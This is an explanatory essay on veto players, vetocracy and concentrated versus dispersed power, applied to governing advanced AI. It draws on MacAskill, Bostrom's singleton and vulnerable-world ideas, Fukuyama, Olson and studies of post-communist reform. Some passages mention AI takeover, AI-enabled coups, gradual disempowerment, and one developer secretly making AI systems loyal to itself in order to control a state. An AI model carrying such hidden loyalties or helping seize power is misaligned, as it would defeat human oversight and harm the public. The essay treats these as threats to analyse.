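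A ruler willing to die could choose the values of those who came next. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will decide what they want. A regime could design a population that sincerely supported it, and would then not need surveillance. He thinks this could also happen without a dictator, if a society gave each new generation the moral views of the day and so lost one of the ways moral views have improved.

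Other causes of change could weaken too. A world government would face no foreign rival. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid the mistakes and surprises that brought down earlier regimes. Once a civilisation had invented nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

People with power have often tried to keep it or to make their beliefs permanent. One of MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Longer lives would make holding on to power more rewarding. Even well-meaning rulers might think it reckless to step down, since a fascist could replace them.

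MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much is still undecided about how well things will go, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, and it depends on AGI arriving and technology then advancing explosively. He notes that a dictatorship would not settle everything at once, because a dictator could choose to give up power, but people who can block a dictatorship don't have to rely on that choice.

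### A proposal to divide power four ways

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) turns Madison's approach into a design for governing AI. It divides society into people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems. An AI system belongs in the fourth group if others must plan around it, must treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts is an example. This claim is about how institutions work and doesn't require AI to be conscious or have legal rights.

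The proposal has a distributed layer, meant to leave room for experiment and local choice, and a central layer, meant to prevent catastrophe and domination. Only some of the paper's suggested mechanisms give anyone a veto.

| Mechanism | Layer | Effect on who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments with a local veto | Distributed | A community can keep an AI system out of its area |
| Competing open-source, public and private AI | Distributed | No new veto, but people have alternatives |
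| Human override in high-stakes decisions | Distributed | A person can overrule the system |
| Sunset clauses on AI's authority to decide | Distributed | The authority ends unless someone renews it |
| Legal duties towards the people affected | Central | No new veto, but deployers must act in those people's interest |
| Oversight bodies with subpoena power | Central | Officials can demand evidence and punish violations |
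| Bans on AI in areas such as criminal sentencing | Central | Nobody can permit it without changing the ban |
| Public AI infrastructure | Central | No new veto, but less dependence on companies |

Sunset clauses make good use of a legislature with many veto players. Such a legislature would struggle to revoke authority it had granted to an AI system. With a sunset clause, the authority expires unless the legislature renews it, so the people who want to keep the system have to find the votes.

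The local veto is narrow. A town could refuse to let an algorithm decide who gets housing benefit, but it couldn't stop a company from training a more powerful model elsewhere or a president from putting one in charge of the army. Counting AI as a fourth group also doesn't guarantee a fourth independent check. If a country's ministry, main bank and army all used systems that one developer had secretly made loyal to itself, that developer could control much of the state, even though power would still appear divided among four groups in the diagram.

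Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall that in 2020 the British government assigned exam grades with an algorithm that marked down students from disadvantaged schools. A public outcry forced the government to drop the algorithm. Such pressure works on a government that needs its citizens' votes and labour, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI could weaken this dependence.

The paper is a conceptual design that has not been tested. It assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy and leaves authoritarian states for separate study. It also warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. Although the proposal is meant to divide power, it calls for small, powerful central bodies to avoid this problem, and says that temporary centralisation may be necessary when AI advances quickly.

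### When majorities and minorities close options

One objection is that people who share power widely can still close off good futures together. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concedes that a tyrannical majority might ban the very best things, and compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. To a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, these drugs may be among the best things people can buy.

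Defenders of vetoes can answer that this is an argument for more vetoes. If a law needs only a majority, two of three equally large groups can ban what the third values most, whereas the third can block the ban if every group must agree. Madison's large republic offers a weaker form of the same protection, because the two groups that agree on this ban would probably disagree about much else.

Requiring all three groups to consent can protect the third group only before the ban passes. Afterwards, the same rule protects the ban, because either of the other two groups can block its repeal. A minority can also block the repeal of a law that nearly everyone has come to regret.

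MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have achieved something like lock-in. Their constitution has helped some of their liberal values last for more than 250 years. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the values might last far longer. People who share them may welcome this, but it would still close off other futures.

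The defenders' best reply is to limit what the vetoes protect. Buterin would reserve the strongest protection for a few institutions, and *The Digital Gorilla* proposes that some grants of authority expire. With both limits, a blocking minority could preserve fewer mistakes. But someone has to decide which institutions deserve permanent protection, and if a majority chooses badly, its decision will be hard to overrule later.

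### When groups threaten one another

The other objection is that groups with different values can bargain by making threats as well as by trading. A group that didn't care about animals might threaten to build vast factory farms unless a group that did care paid it not to. Forethought considers such threats bad in themselves and worse if carried out, because the victims would then get what they most wanted to avoid. It concludes that threats might be quite hard to prevent, and that the future could lose much of its value because of them or even be worse than nothing.

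A single ruler has nobody left to bargain with and no need to threaten anyone, but opportunities for threats increase with the number of groups. With three groups, each can threaten two others, which gives six pairings of threatener and target. With ten groups, there are ninety.

MacAskill would reply that a dictator can simply inflict the harm. Removing the other parties ends the bargaining, but it also leaves the victims without protection. MacAskill also thinks the kind of person who tends to become a dictator is more likely than an average person to bring about extremely bad outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

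When groups have different values, each may also do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything, as Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. If two equally strong groups fight over 100 units and the fight destroys 20, each can expect 40, but a peaceful split gives each 50. He recommends democracy, moral tolerance, trade and global governance as ways to encourage such agreements. But these measures don't remove the incentive to make threats. If one group can cause the other a loss of 30, it may demand 80 units instead of 50, and the other may accept.

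Spreading the power to cause harm is different from spreading the power to refuse. If ten groups can each build a terrible weapon alone, each can make a credible threat. Requiring the consent of all ten, including the intended victims, before anyone can build it removes that ability. The case for many vetoes is therefore stronger here than the case for dispersing power in general, provided that the groups can detect and stop anyone who builds the weapon without permission.

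A party can still use a veto as a threat, for example by refusing to approve a budget until it gets what it wants. Usually the worst it can do is leave the status quo in place. But when the status quo is dangerous, that can be as bad as an attack, and a party that can block the only rule against a catastrophic technology can demand almost anything in return for its consent.

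## The case for fewer vetoes and a stronger ability to steer

A veto protects people only if the world stays tolerable when nothing passes, and those who want fewer vetoes doubt that it will. Companies, armies and lobbies keep acting while a legislature is deadlocked, and the result can be a future that nobody chose. The argument is easiest to follow in ordinary government, but several writers apply it to the whole world.

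### Vetocracy in the United States

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks American checks and balances have become a "vetocracy". In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he defines this as a process that makes it extremely difficult for electoral majorities to take collective decisions. He blames the combination of overlapping powers, which make it easy for federal, state and local authorities to block one another, and two main parties that are far apart and about equally popular. The first corresponds to the number of veto players in Tsebelis's model, and the second to the distance between them.

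Fukuyama compares how Britain and the United States make their budgets. In Britain, Treasury civil servants draw up the budget on the cabinet's instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. In the United States, the president's budget is mostly a statement of what the president hopes for. Congressional committees work on their own version for months. Party leaders cannot force their members to support it, so they win votes through individual deals, each of which gives lobbyists another chance to influence the budget.

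Many American vetoes appear nowhere in the constitution. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress gave more people the right to sue and left much of the enforcement of its laws to private plaintiffs and courts. Private enforcement cases rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Fukuyama gives the example of the port of Oakland, which planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for a new generation of container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two wildlife agencies and their counterparts in California. Opponents sued over successive plans for disposing of the toxic dredged material. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original cost. A delay that long works much like a veto, even though no plaintiff had the power to forbid the dredging.

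Vetoes can also distort the laws that do pass. Fukuyama thinks the simplest response to the financial crisis of 2008 would have been a cap on the size of banks, so that a reckless one could go bankrupt without a bailout. That law would have been a few pages long. Congress instead passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which runs to hundreds of pages and requires regulators to write many more rules. He concedes that nobody may ever connect the banks' donations to particular votes. But he observes that the banks had found it easy to loosen the rules in the late 1990s, when at least nine federal bodies shared responsibility for finance, and that tightening them again was much harder. The number of vetoes can't explain that difference by itself, since the side that wanted looser rules was also better organised.

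He thinks the system reinforces itself. Americans distrust their government, so Congress writes detailed rules instead of letting agencies use their judgement. The rules make the agencies slow and expensive, which confirms the distrust. The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman (2025), in *The Secular Decline of the American State*, objects that many constitutional theorists focus on restraining the state, although a state without power needs no restraint. He cites *Federalist 51*, in which Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

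Fukuyama still does not recommend a stronger president, because he thinks that adding executive powers to get around a gridlocked legislature often creates as many problems as it solves. He would prefer a parliamentary system, in which one body can decide nearly everything and voters can remove it, but he considers such a change barely conceivable in the United States. The record of presidential power in war supports his caution. Koh (2025) argues in *Concentration of Power in the Executive* that presidents who act alone have made the country increasingly prone to "forever wars". The United States has moved closer to having a single decision-maker on war, but it has not become better at correcting mistakes there.

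### Why stable societies accumulate lobbies

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect more blocking over time, even if nobody amends the constitution. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) builds on the observation that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a limit on steel imports earns ten steel companies an extra $10 million each and costs 100 million households $3 each. The households lose three times as much as the companies gain, but no household will hire a lobbyist to save $3. According to Econlib, Olson expected other industries to notice the steel makers' success and form their own lobbies, for example against imported tyres. Each lobby does a little harm, and growth gradually slows.

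Olson called these groups distributional coalitions because they compete over how to divide wealth instead of creating it. He expected a country to accumulate more of them the longer it stayed stable. According to *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021), he also thought that they decide more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them, because they have crowded agendas and much to bargain over. A society full of them would be slow to change course, whether by adopting new technology or by moving resources when conditions changed.

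The damage a group is willing to do depends on how much of the economy it represents. If a lobby's members own 1% of the economy, they bear about 1% of any loss they cause, so a privilege worth $1 million to them is worth having unless it costs the country more than $100 million. If they own half the economy, the same privilege stops being worthwhile once it costs the country more than $2 million. Olson called such broad groups "encompassing". His theory is an argument for having a few players with wide interests rather than many with narrow ones, but not for having only one.

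Olson called the condition of stable democracies "institutional sclerosis", according to Prospect's *Good government*. He thought West Germany and Japan grew so fast after the Second World War because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed their old lobbies. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because both countries were also rebuilding from ruins and could copy technology from richer ones.

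Fukuyama adopts this account and adds that only a large shock, such as a war or revolution, can stop the process. He also considers the opposite view. Tocqueville thought that private associations taught Americans to work together, and Madison relied on the variety of interests in a large republic. Fukuyama answers that the groups competing for Congress's attention do not represent the whole country. Madison's interests can check one another only if all of them are represented, but the richest people are usually the best organised, while the poor and the many voters with moderate views mostly aren't organised.

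### A single agency at the highest level

Independent states have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because each can refuse to join an agreement. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described the extreme alternative, a "singleton", which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its territory, including taxation. In veto-player theory's terms, the world would have only one veto player.

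By this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might qualify if its followers favored one another, so that outsiders had a reason to adopt it and everyone eventually did. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could prevent an arms race, for example, or stop rival groups from wasting the resources of space in a rush to settle it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

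He gives a more specific reason for wanting such an ability in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over ten years.

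The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- No reliable mechanism solves global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act for money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

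Which of these features the world would have to change depends on the kind of technology it draws.

| Example | Who causes the disaster | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | The few individuals who want mass destruction | Preventive policing everywhere |
| A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A few powerful states with strong incentives to attack | Effective global governance |
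| Global warming several times worse than the real kind | A great many people who each add a little | Global governance, plus enforcement within each country |
| A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who make an honest mistake | More caution, provided that nobody else rushes ahead |

Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, might want to use an easily made bomb and be impossible to deter. He doubts persuasion would help much. By his rough estimate, halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one willing user.

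Better policing would not help if the danger came from governments. Bostrom imagines that in the 1940s American scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler might not wait. Even a government with complete control of its own territory is in this position as long as it has a rival.

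He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of mass surveillance or world government, and says a full evaluation would have to include them. The case for stronger global governance is therefore conditional. People who value national sovereignty might reasonably give it up only if the alternative were as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

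Bostrom also describes less drastic measures. Governments and researchers could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine capable of producing a deadly virus. These measures concentrate control over one technology without creating a single authority over everything, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

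### What deliberate steering requires

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) ask what determines the long-run direction of history, and whether anyone could ever choose it. They argue that for most of the past, blind processes such as physics, biological evolution and the spread of customs determined it. People now plan vaccination campaigns and moon landings, but nobody plans the international order of fifty years from now. Much of what happens on that scale comes from competition and markets. For example, millions of people who liked eating meat brought about factory farming, which many of them find repugnant.

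Deliberate steering means acting on large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. It requires a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that understands how new forces emerge, cares about long-term consequences, and can coordinate on what it thinks would be good. The world currently falls far short on all three. A group that met these requirements could decide which new forces gain influence, including those that arise within the group itself, and so might keep its position indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D call the shift to this kind of steering the Choice Transition. They think it will very likely happen at some point, and that AI could make it happen soon and quickly.

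In this account, divided power makes coherence and foresight harder. People with different preferences have to agree on a direction and keep to it, and each party has to predict what the others will do as well as what technology will do. Five governments deciding how to use military AI form ten pairs, and any pair could start an arms race that neither side wants. A single government has no such pairs, but it can steer only if it is farsighted, internally coherent and able to control events in detail.

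The two authors think the hurdles can probably be overcome, and they do not think a single decision-maker is necessary. Many people with different values could make most of their decisions separately, so long as they could foresee shared problems and agree to avoid them. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate would meet these conditions. They suggest that some of the best outcomes might come from a broad cooperative coalition that learned to steer before any single actor could seize control. They think such a coalition probably isn't feasible yet but may become so.

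Their position is therefore less opposed to dispersed power than the phrase "fewer vetoes" suggests. A coalition can have many members and still steer if they can reach decisions and carry them out. Bostrom similarly allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. In both accounts, the danger is a world where many parties can block a remedy but none can bring one about.

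### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes what might happen in such a world even if no AI system rebelled and nobody plotted to seize power. It first explains why economies, states and cultures now serve people at least moderately well. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work. Companies make coffee, for example, because people want it and have wages to buy it with. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

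AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A company that insisted on close human oversight would decide more slowly than a rival that left decisions to AI, and might eventually go out of business. A government that kept human officials and soldiers could fall behind countries that replaced them with AI. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is often true now of governments with large oil revenues. Output might still grow, so people could become richer while losing their say over what the economy was for.

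An example with invented numbers shows why each actor would continue. Suppose each of ten companies gains 5 by replacing its staff with AI, but each replacement costs each of the ten companies 1, because the former staff buy less. Whatever the others do, a company is 4 better off if it replaces its staff than if it doesn't. If all ten do it, each gains 5 and loses 10, so each ends up 5 worse off. All of them would benefit from a rule against it, but a single veto could block that rule.

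Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people would manage to stop this trend, even if they noticed it and tried. Companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. AI could also give states much more power over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Each step would bring real benefits, such as cheaper services or less crime, so there might be no moment that looked like a disaster.

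The economy, the state and culture also wouldn't necessarily keep one another in check. If the state taxed AI companies and paid an income to people who had lost their jobs, it would ease the economic problem, but citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The same pressures would also push all three systems in the same direction, so they wouldn't act as independent checks.

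The paper is a theoretical argument and gives no probability that any of this will happen. It only partly supports the case for fewer vetoes. It calls for societies to be able to coordinate, but one of the outcomes it warns of is a powerful state that no longer needs its people. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process. The first steps it proposes include measuring the share of national output that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

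### When the strongest agency is wrong

An agency strong enough to correct the world's course can also refuse correction, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of a singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others can overtake it or intervene. Some of its people can leave, new technology can reach it from abroad, and reformers can point to neighbours who are doing better. None of this would be possible if the whole world had one bad government. Bostrom adds that with good enough surveillance and control of people's minds, a singleton might be stable forever, which is also the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

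Whether one decision-maker is safer than ten depends on how far mistakes spread. Suppose each of ten independent countries has a 20% chance of adopting a ruinous policy that harms only itself. The chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million, so at least one country will almost certainly remain for others to copy or move to, whereas a single world government would have a 20% chance of ruining everyone. Now suppose each country has a 2% chance of releasing something that kills people everywhere. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single government that is equally careful. The first calculation applies to most economic and social policy, and the second to the technologies in Bostrom's urn. People who expect AI to be one of those technologies therefore have much more reason to want a strong central authority.

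A single decision-maker may also lack information, because people who fear it will not tell it when it is wrong. Fukuyama grants that lobbyists, though he thinks they do harm, often provide important information about what a policy will do. He argues, though, that a government can listen to many people without giving each of them a veto. In governments that work well, he says, officials consult businesses, civic groups and the media before they decide. Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could compare the results. But both arrangements last only as long as the central authority wants them, because nobody would have the power to make it start listening again if it stopped.

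Defenders of steering also deny that they are asking for a dictator. The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* treats domination by one actor as a seizure of the capacity for collective steering. On this view, a successful AI-enabled coup would leave a society less able to steer, even if its new ruler could act quickly. This is a fair statement of the goal, but it doesn't show how to build an authority that nobody can capture.

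The most practical reply from advocates of fewer vetoes is that too many can endanger the protections vetoes are supposed to provide. Fukuyama told GZERO Media that authoritarian government appeals to people partly because they are "just fed up" with legal constraints on getting things done. If he is right, a government that can build a railway lawfully gives voters less reason to elect someone who promises to ignore the law. But the protections can still matter once such a person has won. Even The American Interest, which published Fukuyama's attack on vetocracy, credited checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts.

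Reducing the number of vetoes is hard because the people who hold them would have to agree. Fukuyama thinks American reform may require a major shock, and Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. For the most dangerous technologies, a shock might come too late. Bostrom thinks that in some cases the means of control would have to be in place before the invention, when the danger was still hypothetical and every party could refuse.

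## The case that the number of vetoes decides little by itself

Some political scientists and economists doubt that each extra veto makes change harder, though people who defend vetoes and people who want fewer of them usually agree that it does. Tsebelis showed that an added veto can never widen the winset, the set of changes that could pass. But which of those changes does pass, if any, also depends on who writes the proposal, what lobbies are willing to pay for, whether the same people will have to bargain again, and what the losers receive.

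### Decisive and resolute governments

In 2001 the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins gave the usual view of the trade-off its standard terms, calling a government decisive if it can change policy and resolute if it can keep to a policy it has adopted. They expected a country to become more resolute and less decisive as its effective number of vetoes increased. Both qualities are useful. A government in a banking crisis may need a new law within days, but few companies will build a power station if the next government can easily take it away.

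The word "effective" excludes vetoes that the absorption rule makes redundant. McCubbins and Stephan Haggard contrasted the separation of powers, which a constitution creates, with the separation of purpose, which exists only if the people who hold those powers want different things.

Cox and McCubbins also expected more vetoes to produce more favours for narrow interests, since each veto player can demand something for its own supporters. But Keefer, who studied banking crises, concluded that the more veto players a country has, the less likely its policies are to favour special interests. Both effects are plausible, because a politician can trade a veto for favours, but a lobby that wants a new favour has to win over every veto player.

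### The winners who stop reform halfway

The fall of communism offered an unusually good test because more than twenty countries began to leave broadly similar economic systems at about the same time, but under different political institutions. Many economists expected market reforms to hurt most people before helping them, and angry voters to throw the reformers out in response. They advised protecting reforming governments from political pressure until the benefits arrived.

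Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found nearly the opposite. By the end of 1995, the postcommunist countries that had reformed furthest had changed their chief executive between three and four times on average, while the slow reformers had done so no more than once. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven leading countries, yet across the whole region the World Bank's scores for economic liberalisation fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly.

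The people who had gained most from the first reforms were the most common obstacle to further ones. Suppose a government allows free exports but keeps the domestic price of oil at a fifth of the world price. A manager who can buy oil at home and sell it abroad will make a large profit. He therefore has good reason to support free exports and oppose the next reform, which would free the domestic price. Similarly, bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed measures to stabilise the economy. Hellman suggests that such winners may have an implicit veto over each further step, which would make them informal veto players who want reform to stop halfway.

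Stopping halfway hurt everyone else. By 1994, output was 83% of its 1989 level in the most advanced reformers and 72% in the slowest, but only 65% and 57% in the two groups between them. Income inequality also rose fastest in those middle groups.

Hellman's remedy was to give the losers more say, so that the winners could not decide alone. Countries with larger governing coalitions had reformed further (a correlation of 0.72), as had those with stronger political rights (0.78). Both measures capture the winners' power only indirectly, and Hellman did not claim to have proved a cause. Countries close to Western Europe, for example, might have had both broader coalitions and stronger reasons to reform. Slantchev's *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* tested Hellman's account against the older one and also found that the losers did not endanger reform.

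Half-finished AI rules could create winners of the same kind. If a licensing law kept new companies out of frontier training but put few limits on existing licence holders, those companies would want the law to stay unchanged.

### Raising the price of a bad reform

If the problem is the winners' influence, more veto players might reduce it. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2010) shows formally that veto players can encourage change by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient reform. In the paper's model, more veto players also make a reform less likely to be undone.

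Suppose factory owners would gain 10 more from a partial reform than from a full one. Each veto player prefers the full reform and would want a payment of 4 to approve the partial one. With two veto players, the owners can pay 8 and still come out ahead. With three, they would have to pay 12, more than the 10 they would gain, so the full reform passes. The third veto also protects the full reform afterwards, because the owners would have to pay all three players to replace it with the partial one.

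This example works only if the owners prefer the full reform to none. If they preferred the old system, they could pay one veto player to block any change, and with more players to choose from they might find a cheaper one. Similarly, once a partial reform is in force, the owners need only one friendly veto player to keep it. Extra vetoes therefore do the most good before the winners have secured a partial reform. Hellman's winners appeared only after the first reforms had passed.

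An earlier draft, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2007), reached a similar conclusion by a different route, noting that a new veto player sometimes also becomes the agenda setter. Suppose a line runs from a planned economy at 0 to a full market economy at 100, and a country stands at 10. A president who decides alone and has an ideal point of 50 will move it to 50. Now suppose parliament, with an ideal point of 70, gains a veto and the right to write the bills. The president will accept anything up to 90, so parliament gets 70. Adding the second veto player has increased the change from 40 points to 60, although the winset is no wider than before.

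The result holds only if both players want to move in the same direction and the newcomer wants to go further. If the economy had already reached 60, a president acting alone would take it back to 50, but if parliament also had to consent, no change would pass. The requirement that speeds up early reform therefore also protects it later. Gehlbach and Malesky concluded that people who wrote constitutions with strong presidents in the hope of rapid reform may have miscalculated.

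They tested this on 24 post-communist countries, with 282 yearly observations. They measured reform by averaging eight ratings by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, on subjects such as prices, trade, privatisation and banking, and converting the average to a scale from 0 to 100. For veto players they used an index by Witold Henisz that counts the formal bodies outside the executive's control, so it leaves out, for example, a legislature controlled by the executive's own party.

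In countries that had barely begun to reform, a typical increase in veto players (one standard deviation) was associated with about 2 points more change a year, which is large relative to the average yearly change of 3.8 points. The association fell to zero at a reform score between 43 and 51, depending on the statistical model, and was negative at higher scores. At a score of 80, the same increase was associated with an estimated 1 to 1.5 points less change a year.

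The turning point also varied with the difficulty of the reform. Few people opposed small privatisation, such as selling shops, and extra vetoes were associated with more change until a country reached about 83 on the scale for that reform. Restructuring large enterprises threatened many jobs, and its turning point was about 40. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the lower turning point for the harder reform fits the idea that extra vetoes begin to obstruct reform when people stop agreeing about its direction.

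Gehlbach and Malesky got broadly the same results with two other measures of veto players, and they allowed for differences in democracy, wealth and distance from Western Europe. They couldn't directly observe who controlled the agenda or what each player wanted. The same region's history supports both the draft and the later article, so the evidence doesn't show clearly whether control of the agenda or the price of lobbying explains the pattern.

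### Too few vetoes and too many in a crisis

Reform after communism took years, but governments in a financial crisis have only weeks to act. The political scientist Andrew MacIntyre compared four countries in the Asian crisis of 1997–98 and argued that having either very few or very many vetoes leads to bad policy at such times.

Thailand's six-party coalition government needed to deal with failing finance companies, but some politicians in the coalition had ties to them, and the government delayed while investors lost confidence. Indonesia had the opposite problem, because President Suharto could act without anyone's consent. His government responded quickly at first. It then postponed large investment projects, but soon let some of them go ahead. It closed 16 banks, but one of Suharto's sons, who had owned part of one, was soon back in banking. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad,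 also faced few constraints and changed course abruptly. In the Philippines, where the president had to work with a two-chamber Congress, policy was steadier and investors reacted less badly.

MacIntyre argues that a rescue plan has to be prompt and believable. Investors may not trust a plan that a leader can announce alone, because the leader can also cancel it without anyone's consent. Haggard, who also studied these crises, gave more weight to the danger that dispersed authority will prevent necessary reforms after a shock. His argument suggests that governments with very few veto players should recover best.

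Four countries are too few to settle the matter. The Philippines had also attracted less foreign money during the preceding boom, so less could leave. But the Indonesian case shows that having one veto player is not enough for effective correction. Suharto could adopt a remedy overnight, but people doubted he would keep to it because he could abandon it just as freely.

### Bargaining with the same people again

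Cox and McCubbins's trade-off predicts that countries with stable policies will be bad at adapting them. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein 2010), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, begins with two countries that don't fit this prediction. Chile's policies were more credible than Argentina's, yet Chile was also better at adjusting them after a shock or a failure.

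The paper explains this with a model in which politicians think about the future. For example, three parties might disagree about two issues, with ideal points that form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 10. Each party's loss from a policy is the square of the distance between the policy and the party's ideal point. In each of two periods, two parties chosen at random hold power, and both must agree to any change. They settle on the midpoint between them, 5 units from each, so each loses 25. The excluded party is about 8.7 units away and loses 75.

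After choosing a policy, the two parties in power can fix it for the next period, for example by writing it into the constitution. Each has a one-in-three chance of being out of power in that period. If they leave the policy open, the expected loss for each is ⅔ × 25 + ⅓ × 75, or about 41.7. If they fix it, each loses 25 plus the harm from being unable to respond to new conditions. So they will fix it if they expect that harm to be less than about 16.7.

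If all three parties have a veto, none of them can be excluded later. They choose the centre of the triangle, where each loses about 33.3. Fixing that policy would protect nobody and would prevent adjustment, so they leave it open. The extra veto makes policy more adaptable here because the parties had bound their successors out of fear of exclusion. Tommasi and colleagues give Argentina's Convertibility regime, which tied the peso to the dollar, as a dramatic example of a policy that became extremely costly to leave.

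The model is weak on the point in dispute. If conditions change a little and all three parties' ideal points shift by the same small amount, the old policy will still be inside the new triangle. Any change would then move policy further from at least one party's ideal point, and that party would refuse. The paper avoids this deadlock by assuming that the parties move to the new centre, but that assumption needs some reason for a party to give up a little now.

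Repeated bargaining can supply that reason. In a second model, a government's budget does the most good if it goes each year to whichever sector has just suffered a shock. The veto players can follow that rule, or divide the money among themselves and lose one another's future cooperation. If the budget is 100, two veto players who cheat can take 50 each, but five can take only 20 each. Each member of the larger group gains less by cheating, so the group may find it easier to keep to a rule that is stable and also responds to events.

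The argument holds only if players expect to need one another later. A government or company that expected AI to give it a decisive lead within two years might see little reason to protect its reputation for keeping bargains.

Tommasi and colleagues also compared many countries, controlling for income, region and type of legal system. They found no sign that more stable policies were less adaptable, or that countries with more veto players on Henisz's index adapted less well. But a competent civil service could make a country's policies both steadier and easier to adjust, which would hide a trade-off that every government still faces. Even so, the comparison suggests that differences in the number of vetoes matter less than other differences between countries.

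### Paying the people who lose

Governments can also get past many vetoes by compensating the people who would use them. The political scientist Johannes Lindvall argues in *Reform Capacity* (2017) that governments that share power can be as capable of reform as those that concentrate it, if they can compensate the losers. If closing a coal mine is worth $100 million to a country and costs the mining region $40 million, a payment of $50 million to the region leaves both better off. The mine still closes, and the region's veto changes only who gets the money.

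Tsebelis excluded this kind of bargain across issues from his model. Its result is easy to state when payment costs nothing to arrange, but in practice taxes do some damage, officials make mistakes, and people exaggerate their losses. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, includes these costs in a model of reform.

In the model, a reformer proposes a change and decides what share of the losers, q, to compensate. The reform must pass n veto points, stages at which somebody can stop it. If there are L losers and each uncompensated loser raises the chance of rejection at each veto point by φ, the reform passes with probability (1 − φL(1 − q))ⁿ. A dollar of compensation costs 1 + θ dollars, where θ measures the waste. A reform worth R without compensation is worth R(1 − θLq²) with it. The reformer chooses q to maximize the reform's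 value multiplied by its probability of passing.

The next table applies the formulas to invented values, with φ = 1 and L = 0.5. At these values, each veto point would reject the reform half the time if the losers received nothing.

| Veto points | Useful reform passes if $1 of compensation costs $1.50 | Useful reform passes if $1 of compensation costs $4 | Harmful reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|
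| 1 | 93% | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 48% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 39% | 13% |

When compensation is cheap, a second veto point makes a useful reform more likely to pass, because the reformer responds to the greater risk of defeat by compensating everyone. When compensation is expensive, the reformer leaves many losers unpaid, and each extra veto point lowers the chance that the reform passes. Harmful reforms are always less likely to pass with more veto points. In the model, politicians propose them because the proposal itself wins support, so they have no reason to spend money on getting them passed.

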